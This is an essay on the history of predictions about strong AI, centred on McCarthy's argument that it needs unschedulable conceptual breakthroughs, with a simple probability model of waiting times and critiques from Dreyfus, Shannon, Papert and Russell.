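# Why many researchers judged strong AI neither likely nor desirable: the conceptual breakthroughs argument and its reception

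## What strong AI means, and the early promises that sceptics answered

Strong AI is a machine that can solve problems as generally as a person can. It could work on a contract, a broken pump or a mathematical proof, whereas an ordinary program does only the job it was designed for. Researchers have pursued strong AI on and off since artificial intelligence (AI) became a field in the mid-1950s, and many of them have doubted that it was close. Doubters commonly argue that strong AI needs several fundamental discoveries that nobody has yet made, and that we shouldn't expect it soon because discoveries can't be scheduled. Some of them, and some people who never shared their doubts, have also held that strong AI is the wrong goal. Both judgements were largely replies to confident forecasts by the field's founders, which later writers have often misquoted.

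### Two meanings of one term

The term has a second meaning, which comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the bolder claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things.

Searle attacked the bolder claim with a thought experiment. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching strings of symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, and after enough practice his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands none of the story. A computer running the same program does only what Searle does in the room,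 so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

In his Chinese room argument, Searle grants that a machine could answer every question as well as a native speaker, but argues that it could do so without understanding anything. Someone can therefore accept or reject the argument and still expect machines to take over most intellectual work within a decade, or only after centuries. In this report, "strong AI" always means general problem-solving ability, and "strong AI in the philosopher's sense" means the claim about minds that Searle disputed.

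Here, strong AI and human-level AI both mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is today's name for much the same goal. A small group of researchers adopted that name after the AI winter of the 1990s (a period when funding and confidence fall after disappointed hopes), and technology companies took it up much later.

Strong AI has never had an agreed test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing declined to define "machine" or "think" and substituted a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Searle's Chinese room argument was partly an attack on the adequacy of that test. There was still no agreed test in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several people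 who had thought about the subject for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said AGI had arrived years earlier with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any request, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, said a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn better from it. Ben Goertzel, also an early AGI researcher, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than Goertzel but did nothing Goertzel could not do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark.

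These three hardly disagree about what the machines can do, but their standards for AGI differ. One requires breadth, another efficient learning, and the third originality. A forecast of AGI by some date can come true by one standard and fail by the others, which makes past predictions harder to score than they look.

### Conceptual breakthroughs and scaling

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea about how to produce intelligent behaviour. Scaling, by contrast, means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models with broadly the same methods.

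Backpropagation is the standard example of a conceptual breakthrough. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When a network with many layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which connections caused the error. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed, so that a training program can adjust each one to reduce the error. Somebody had to think of this procedure, because faster computers alone would not have supplied it. It is now the core of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on which today's leading systems depend.

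In a 2017 essay, the blogger srconstantin argued that if strong AI came within a hundred years or so, it would come through some conceptual breakthrough and not merely from enlarging and adjusting the deep learning systems of the day. The blogger counted neural networks (1957) and backpropagation (1986) as major advances, and particular network designs, such as convolutional networks for images (1998), as minor ones. Other well-informed people had told srconstantin that not even minor advances were needed for strong AI.

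The boundary of what counts as a breakthrough is vague, and much of the later argument depends on where people draw it. The claim that strong AI needs breakthroughs is almost certainly true if every useful design change counts, but it could more easily be false, and is much more interesting, if only ideas on the scale of backpropagation do. Breakthroughs are also hard to date. A correction to the same essay traces backpropagation to Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis, twelve years before the usual date, so a breakthrough can evidently exist for some time before the field recognises it.

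### What Simon, Good and Minsky forecast

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was joint work with Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It distinguished well-structured problems, which one can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague or no procedure exists. Most executive decisions involve ill-structured problems. Simon said computers could now begin to work on these too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a result.

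Four predictions followed, each with a ten-year deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them at length. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's fuller wording, of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

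The sentence that made the talk notorious had no deadline. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the early predictions in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by "a visible future", though next to the four ten-year predictions it sounds like a few decades.

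The confidence rested mainly on the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw that searched for proofs in mathematical logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from the work of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. This was a real achievement, though in a domain where every problem is already written in symbols. Simon did warn the audience that examples of successful heuristic programs were "still very few". The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, forty years after the talk instead of the predicted ten.

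The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately mocked the predictions in a letter to the society's journal, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." A quarter of a century later, a writer in The New York Review of Books still used the "machines that think" sentence as the only example needed to show how computer enthusiasts boast.

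Simon's other famous forecast dates from 1960, though many writers give 1965. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this forecast alone. In the next sentence of the original essay, which was about whether machines would manage the corporation, Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a program, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI.

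Simon's prediction was partly wrong even when read in context. He wrote that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that "economically" people would go on doing some of it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that comparative advantage concerns who is relatively better at a task. A manager who types faster than the secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary if the manager's lead in management is larger. By the same reasoning, people would keep some jobs even if machines outdid them at every job. It is therefore a misreading to treat Simon's prediction as a forecast that human work would end, but his technical claim was plainly wrong by 1980. Langlois judges that Simon's essay has held up remarkably well on the division of labour between people and computers.

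I. J. Good (1959), a British mathematician and cryptologist, guessed in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on". He expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

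Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that strong AI would arrive in 1978 and cost about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. Good also allowed that this might be wrong and that machines might merely prove very useful for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired poetry. In 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* called it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. This is a higher bar than strong AI, but Good thought a machine of ordinary human ability could probably reach it at double the cost. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good's estimate had moved to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

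Marvin Minsky of MIT made a less exact prediction. In 1961 Minsky, who was then 33 and died in 2016, wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and added that Simon and his colleagues probably agreed. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that he was convinced that, within a generation, few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In a 1961 panel discussion he had also said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. To consider this possible, Minsky must have supposed that what was missing was mostly programming.

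Minsky probably did not make the forecast most often quoted as his. Brad Darrach (1970), writing in *Life* magazine about the Stanford robot Shakey, reported him as saying "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

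The article's other errors also make it less credible. It misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey as able to roam the moon for months, when the real robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky may still have said something of the kind. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and there is no trace in print before 1981 of Minsky's later account that he had shared John McCarthy's deliberately vague range of four to 400 years. But the quotation is too unreliable to support any argument about what researchers believed, and the 1967 statement, which nobody disputes, is sufficient evidence of optimism.

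These three men did not speak for everyone, and most early publications in the field gave no dates. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who was planning for a partnership between people and computers, cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He added that the wait might be ten years or 500. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked "Will I live so long?" after hearing Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do.

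### Four claims that people run together

Sceptics answered the founders with at least four different claims: that strong AI is impossible, that it is far off, that it needs new ideas, and that nobody should build it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can hold almost any one of them without the others.

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that strong AI is impossible, relying on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove. People sometimes cite Searle in support of the same view, but he concludes that no program is sufficient for a mind, which doesn't limit what a machine can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique can be read as setting a permanent limit on computers or as calling for different methods. He often writes that a "digital computer" cannot do something, but as Muehlhauser points out, other passages make clear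 that he meant a computer programmed with the rule-following techniques of the day.

The need for new ideas implies that strong AI is far off only if those ideas will be slow to arrive. A shortage of hardware could also delay strong AI, even if everybody understood its principles. Good's own worry in 1959 was the sheer number of neurons in the human cortex. Needing new ideas also doesn't rule strong AI out, and srconstantin says outright that it is not impossible in principle and that researchers were already working on approaches that might achieve it.

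Whether anyone should build strong AI is a question about value and risk, and it is more urgent the sooner one expects success. B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. His objection does not depend on how soon such a machine could be built. I. J. Good answered that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. In 1965 Good held that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought, that the machine would still probably arrive within 35 years, and that human survival depended on building it early.

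## The argument that many discoveries must come first

I. J. Good expected the missing understanding of thought to arrive within a few decades. John McCarthy refused to guess, and he gave the clearest account of why nobody could predict when strong AI would arrive. He was as much an insider as Simon or Minsky, having proposed the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and later founded Stanford University's AI project. He worked towards strong AI for most of his career and never doubted that it was possible.

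### Five to 500 years

In December 1972 McCarthy wrote notes to justify continued support from DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the field, including his own laboratory. He treated intelligence as a collection of "intellectual mechanisms" and saw the basic job of AI research as identifying, studying and programming them. He wrote that machines do much better than people at tasks that need only mechanisms researchers already understand. The known mechanisms could handle chess and theorem proving only up to a point, and no one was close to a machine with all human abilities.

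McCarthy thought he could not give a definite date for human-level intelligence because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. It was clear to him that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one". After that, human-level intelligence might take only a few more years, or it might require many successive discoveries. He thought people could say only that it would take between five and 500 years.

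McCarthy's range is the conclusion of an argument, although it sounds like a joke. He was also asking for money, which could have biased him in either direction. A nearer date would presumably have pleased a military sponsor, so he had some reason not to give such a wide range. But no sponsor can hold a researcher to a deadline 500 years away, and he compared AI to physics and chemistry as a long-term project that deserved steady support. He was defending the field, as he was when he reviewed James Lighthill's critical report to the British government.

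McCarthy gave a better-known version a few years later, in a 1977 article that Muehlhauser tracked down. He said that further work would need "conceptual breakthroughs". He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and said "you want the Einsteins first". Money and engineering can finish the job once somebody has had the ideas, but they achieve little before then.

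Muehlhauser found no use of the five-to-500 range before 1977 and guessed that McCarthy had started out about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. The 1972 notes show that the range was in use more than four years earlier, but they don't contradict the guess. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If so, he wrote the notes near the end of that decade.

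Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a longer recipe that adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. He dates it to 1978 and presents it as the moment when McCarthy resignedly gave up a purist idea of AI. McCarthy's later writings don't support that reading. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether we would ever reach human-level AI and answered "Sure", though he gave the date as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He didn't think more of the same would be enough, whether that meant a thousandfold increase in computer speed, more facts of the same kind in Cyc (a very large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge) or bigger neural nets. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and warned that his own were probably not enough.

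McCarthy sometimes sounded more hopeful. The abstract of a lecture he gave in 2000 listed open problems in representing knowledge and searching through possibilities, and he expected that people then starting in AI would most likely formulate and solve them. That suggests a working lifetime rather than five centuries. But fifty years after the founding workshop at Dartmouth College, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he still saw no plausible and widely accepted plan for reaching human-level AI.

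### The steps of the argument

Many other people have used McCarthy's reasoning, usually to reach a stronger conclusion than his. Laid out in full, the stronger version goes like this:

1. Known methods will not produce strong AI, however much computing power, data or labour people put into them.
2. What these methods lack is fundamental ideas.
3. Strong AI needs several such ideas, and researchers cannot reach some of them until they have others.
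4. Nobody can schedule a discovery.
5. So nobody should expect strong AI soon.

McCarthy asserted the first, second and fourth steps. He qualified the third with "perhaps" and did not draw the fifth in these texts. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, "and therefore it cannot be predicted" when human-level intelligence would arrive. To conclude that it will not arrive soon, the sceptic must also claim that such ideas are slow to arrive.

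**Known methods are not enough.** McCarthy argued that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a huge amount of computation to match them, the programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was the board game Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. He thought human players divide a position into smaller parts, analyse each one separately and then work out how they interact. Chess programs also lacked this mechanism, but they made up for it by doing thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much for Deep Blue.

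The rule is a reasonable test of what programmers understand but a much worse test of what machines will be able to do, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without the mechanism. McCarthy conceded more broadly in the 2004 slides that a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding" of intelligence that people would have gained if the logic-based approach succeeded.

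This concession seems to me to be the weakest point in the whole argument.

Someone who finds a sufficiently general way for machines to learn does not have to discover each mechanism separately. McCarthy doubted that the learning programs of his day were close to this, because a program can learn only what it can represent, and he thought nearly all of them could represent very little. Nine years after he complained about Go, a program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, having learned from human games and from playing against itself.

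McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He gave this as his own opinion, without a calculation to support it, and noted that others thought much faster machines were necessary as well as new ideas.

The disagreement affects whether anyone can forecast human-level AI at all, because a person who thinks that ideas are the bottleneck has no trend to extend. Computer speed has a long and fairly regular trend, so a person who thinks that speed is the bottleneck can extend it until it reaches some estimate of the brain's computing power. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three used this method.

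In *AI will be simple*, a short recorded clip, McCarthy uses the history of logic to argue that AI depends on several ideas that come in order. He points out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole invented about 150 years later. Boole in turn did not invent predicate calculus, which also covers statements about "all" and "some". McCarthy says that these ideas are on the surface of our own minds and that each step still took a long time.

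The history of formal logic shows discoveries coming in sequence, but it is a poor guide to how long the next one will take. Very few people worked on formal logic between Leibniz and Boole. The next step came much faster, with Gottlob Frege publishing a predicate calculus in 1879, about three decades after Boole's first book on logic.

The missing discoveries are also hard to count. In ordinary mathematical logic, learning a new fact never forces you to withdraw a conclusion, but in common-sense reasoning it can. If you are told that something is a bird, you infer that it can fly, and you take this back when you hear that it is a penguin. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning, and they have been building formal systems for it since the 1970s. McCarthy thought in 2006 that human-level AI based on logic required it, and that nobody had yet discovered how to do it generally enough. It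 is hard to say whether researchers had made this discovery by then, or half made it. A system that learns from examples might never need it in this form, so the number of missing discoveries depends on which approach researchers take, and nobody knows that in advance.

The fact that nobody can schedule a discovery proves less than people tend to assume, because events that can't be scheduled can still be forecast if we know roughly how often they happen. Insurers price the risk of car accidents this way. But there have been few fundamental discoveries in AI, and people disagree about which ones count, so nobody has a reliable rate. Other ways of forecasting have not settled the matter. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) drew on 75 experts and found no consensus on how to predict progress. Some of them thought a slowdown was by far the most likely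 outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

### A simple model of the wait

A simple model shows how much the missing numbers matter. If each discovery has the same chance of arriving in any given year, with an average wait of τ years, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. After ten years without the discovery, the average remaining wait is still τ.

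If strong AI needs n discoveries, and work on each can begin only when the one before it is complete, the chance of having all of them by time t is

P(t) = 1 − Σ(k=0 to n−1) e^(−t/τ) (t/τ)^k / k!

Each term in the sum is the chance that researchers have made exactly k discoveries by time t. Adding the terms from zero up to n − 1 gives the chance that they have made fewer than n, and subtracting this from one gives the chance that they have made all n. If they can instead pursue all n discoveries at once, that chance is (1 − e^(−t/τ))^n.

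The table gives the chance of finishing within 20 years.

| Discoveries needed | Average wait of 5 years each | 15 years each | 50 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 74% | 33% |
| Two, one after another | 91% | 38% | 6% |
| Five, one after another | 37% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| Five, all pursued at once | 91% | 22% | 0.4% |

The middle column gives the sceptic's best case. Fifteen years is not a long wait for a fundamental idea, and a single discovery would probably arrive within the 20 years, but five in a row very probably would not. Someone who is confident that a long series of discoveries remains, and that none will come quickly, has good reason not to expect strong AI soon.

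But the conclusion depends on all of those assumptions. If researchers can work on the five discoveries at the same time, the chance of completing them within 20 years rises from 1.2% to 22%, and the average time to complete them all falls from 75 years to about 34. The rate of discovery matters just as much. Five successive discoveries that take five years each on average are slightly more likely to be finished in 20 years than one that takes fifty on average. We can therefore infer very little from the need for several more breakthroughs unless we also know how fast breakthroughs come.

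McCarthy said he did not know how many discoveries were needed. Suppose someone thinks strong AI is equally likely to need one discovery or five in a row, each taking an average of 15 years. The chance of getting there within 20 years is the average of 74% and 1.2%, or about 37%. Averaging the number of discoveries instead would wrongly give 15%, which is the chance of making three discoveries in a row in that time.

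Uncertainty about the number of discoveries needed also makes both very early and very late dates more likely. In this example, there is one chance in ten that strong AI arrives within about three and a half years, and one chance in ten that it takes more than a century. Someone who is sure that the number is two would give almost the same chance of strong AI within 20 years, 38%, but their corresponding range would be only about eight to 58 years.

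The model also helps interpret McCarthy's range. One discovery with an average wait of 120 years would arrive between five and 500 years from now about 94% of the time, which is close to what he said. Five successive discoveries averaging 24 years each have the same average total, but the chance of all five arriving within five years is about three in a million. Five years makes sense as a lower limit only if McCarthy took seriously the possibility that very little was missing or that the missing ideas might come very fast. He never said how likely he thought different parts of the range were, so nobody can turn it into a forecast for any particular decade.

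Long waits do give the sceptic some support. Suppose 20 years pass without strong AI, and the person who is split evenly between one discovery and five can't tell how many discoveries have been made in that time. Such a wait is much more likely if the number was five, so the person should now put about 79% on five. The chance of success in the next 20 years drops from 37% to 25%. By 2006 McCarthy had seen fifty years of disappointment, and it was reasonable for him to take them as evidence that a lot was missing.

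The real process is messier than the model. The number of researchers has grown enormously, which should shorten the waits, and AI itself might shorten them further. Later discoveries could also be harder than earlier ones, and somebody has to build the system after the last idea arrives. I have no good way to estimate how these effects balance, and the model

 leaves them all out. Its use is to show which numbers a confident forecast, early or late, has to supply.

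### Russell's reply from nuclear physics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, attacked the assumption that the waits for these discoveries are long. He did so in a 2014 online discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier had complained that talking about machines taking over adds a layer of religious thinking to a technical field, and that overpromising leads to another AI winter every few years. Russell took a reply by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to suggest that the wait would last centuries.

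Russell answered with a story about atomic energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, called hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a road in London when he thought of a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons that split further atoms. Russell concluded that the time between an expert declaring something impossible and the idea that makes it possible is sometimes measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

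The story is an effective reply to anyone who treats an expert's failure to see a method as evidence that no method is near. Rutherford knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, yet his confidence was no guide to what Szilard would think of the next morning. In the model's terms, an individual wait can be very short even when the average wait is long.

The example of Rutherford and Szilard is much weaker evidence against McCarthy, whose range started at five years. It also leaves out most of the work between the idea and a reactor. In 1933 Szilard had an idea for a chain reaction but no element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. Szilard carried out his own demonstration with uranium in March 1939, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. That was a little over nine years after Rutherford's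 dismissal, and it took several steps that depended on one another. So the history supports both McCarthy's picture of successive discoveries and Russell's point that they can come quickly.

The comparison has two other limits. First, Russell picked a case where the idea came fast, and one case doesn't show how often that happens. McCarthy's example of a slow one, the 150 years between Leibniz and Boole, is just as real. Second, it is harder to search for something you can't describe. Szilard knew he was looking for an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs, but McCarthy complained in 1972 that AI researchers had not yet worked out what their main problems were.

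Russell agrees that breakthroughs are needed. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises a February 2026 podcast in which he said that AGI was several major breakthroughs away and that scaling had only let people pretend that current methods had no limits. One of his reasons was that a person can learn from four or five examples what a machine might need billions to learn. He also called breakthroughs inherently unpredictable. He therefore shares most of McCarthy's premises, but he objects to people who take comfort from them.

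In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the time to start work on a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. The asteroid's arrival date would be known, but if strong AI depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule, people may not know when they have only a year left.

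## What early sceptics said was missing, from the 1960s to the 1980s

When McCarthy complained in 1972 that AI researchers had not identified their main problems, sceptics had already been suggesting some for about a decade. Most of their criticism concerned symbolic AI, the leading approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which programmers write explicit rules and a computer applies them to symbols. Some critics blamed that method, while others made the much bigger claim that the digital computer itself was at fault. The most famous critic alternated between these views.

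### Shannon's different kind of computer

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spoke at the 1961 panel where Minsky praised the IBM 704. A friend had once drawn a chart ranking computer scientists by how close they believed machines were to thinking, and had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the believers' side.

In his remarks, which Muehlhauser reprints at length, Shannon granted that a computer with enough memory can imitate any other machine, including the brain if the brain is a machine. But he added that the imitation usually runs much more slowly than the original, and that somebody must first describe the original in complete detail, which nobody could do for the brain. He also thought computers and brains worked very differently. One wrong connection would generally make a computer malfunction, while the brain looked partly randomly wired and kept working when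 many of its parts failed. Computers did one small operation at a time, while the brain seemed to do a great many at once.

Shannon made a version of the breakthroughs argument that described the missing idea. He concluded that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single part has a simple function. An engineer could say what a group of components did together, but not what a particular transistor was for. He expected suitably small components within a decade, but thought the design might be very hard for people to invent and would need "very penetrating insights".

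The description fits a modern neural network well, since people can seldom say what one connection in it is for. But engineers did not need a new type of computer to build one. They simulate the network on digital chips, as Shannon's point about imitation allows, and recover the lost speed by using chips that do many operations at once. In 1963 Shannon noted that simulated networks had at most a few thousand nerve cells, against the ten billion he thought the brain had. He predicted no spectacular results from them within a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He had higher hopes for heuristic programs, such as those Simon and Newell wrote.

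### What Dreyfus said programs lacked

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mainly criticised heuristic programs. According to Brey (2001), he was recruited to evaluate the AI programme led by Newell and Simon at the RAND corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked on computers. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared Newell and Simon to alchemists and reviewed four areas of research. It judged that game playing, problem solving and translation had started impressively and then stalled, and that pattern recognition had started late and soon stalled too. Dreyfus thought people avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs by using abilities that the programs lacked.

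Dreyfus called one of these abilities fringe consciousness, the awareness of things outside the centre of attention, such as a ticking clock that you notice only when it stops. His main evidence was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player says he notices that a rook is undefended, and then works through what he could do about it. Dreyfus wanted to know how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before making a move, so the player can hardly have checked every piece and every threat. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, which the player never considers one by one, had made the area around the rook look interesting. He called this "zeroing in" and the step-by-step analysis that follows "counting out", which was all that programs could do.

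People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program to plan its proofs in logic before working out the details, so they sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they had done the sorting themselves, before the program ran, so the insight was theirs. If they wrote a second program to do the sorting, it would need its own way of telling what mattered, and the same problem would remain.

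Dreyfus's third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, who might be near enough a mile away. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as the occasion requires. Dreyfus thought a computer had to settle every meaning completely before it could start. Since each word's meaning depends on the words around it, the computer would need to settle the other words before it could settle any one of them.

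He believed that people combine all three abilities when they recognise a painting as a Cézanne. They compare it with a typical Cézanne, though there may be no list of features that every Cézanne shares.

Dreyfus expected computers to do well at tasks with simple, complete rules, and wrote that a chess player who could use a machine to count out possible moves would be a formidable opponent. But he thought digital computers could not handle everyday activities, including the use of ordinary language, and that real progress on these would require an entirely different kind of machine.

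### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

Counting out fails because of the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that considers all of them, all the opponent's replies and so on must examine 35 lines of play to look one half-move (a turn by one player) ahead, 35 × 35 = 1,225 to look two ahead, and 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, to look six ahead, which is only three turns for each player.

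| Half-moves ahead | Draughts, at 7 legal moves a turn | Chess, at 35 legal moves a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 1,225 |
| 6 | about 118,000 | about 1.8 billion |
| 10 | about 280 million | about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | about 8 × 10¹⁶ | about 7.6 × 10³⁰ |

Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. A computer a thousand times faster can look not quite two half-moves further ahead in chess.

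Dreyfus understood the principle but sometimes got the numbers wrong. He wrote that in draughts a program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry reply, complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert suggested seven as the average number of legal moves in draughts. With that average, a program that took a millionth of a second per line would need about 2,500 years to search twenty half-moves deep.

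Chess programs therefore have to ignore most lines of play. A program that follows only the five most promising moves at each turn examines just 15,625 lines to look six half-moves ahead, but it may discard a queen sacrifice that looks absurd until the sixth. Dreyfus wrote that every known heuristic either excluded some possibly good moves or left the exponential growth in place.

He was right that the growth remains, but a method called alpha-beta pruning can reduce it a great deal and still always choose a move as good as the full search would. Suppose a program has found a safe move and is considering a second. If one of the opponent's replies to the second move wins the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without looking at the other replies. In the best case, pruning reduces the 1.8 billion lines to about 86,000, which roughly doubles how far ahead a program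 can look with the same amount of computation.

Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert soon arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of that sentence, but he had also written that computers were probably near the limit of what they could do, and he was wrong about chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by counting out an enormous number of moves.

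Chess suited computers unusually well because its rules define every legal move and exactly what counts as a win. The combinatorial explosion was a bigger problem for programs meant to deal with the messier world outside games, and James Lighthill emphasised it in his 1973 report to the British government.

### Why common sense was hard to write down

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation whom Dreyfus quotes at length, gave the best example of what programs did not know. In a story about a child called John who looks for his toy box and finds it, the sentence "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. Readers understand this at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Grammar and a dictionary are not enough to work it out. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do so, except by a trick that would fail on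 the next example.

Bar-Hillel rejected the obvious remedy of giving the computer the facts. He called supplying a translation program with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite. People also don't realize that they know most of these facts. Nobody teaches children that a toy box won't fit inside a fountain pen, and a programmer might think of writing it down only after seeing a bad translation. Many of the facts also have exceptions, such as birds that cannot fly.

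Even with a complete list of facts, a program would still have to decide which ones matter. Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. A program could do fairly well using each horse's age, jockey and past results. But occasionally a race might depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The program can't check every such possibility and still place a bet, but if it ignores them all, it will sometimes miss one that affects the result.

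Papert replied that people miss these things too. Most bettors don't know about the horse's allergies, he argued, so Dreyfus was judging the machine against a superhuman bettor. This seems right about the racecourse, but it doesn't answer the playpen example, which hardly any reader gets wrong.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus imagined a computer reading through its entire list of facts every time, when nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find one number. Good indexing solves the problem of finding a fact once you know what to look up, but it helps much less when you don't know what would be relevant. Papert admitted that mathematicians knew almost nothing about how fast a computer could find the closest match to a given item in a large list.

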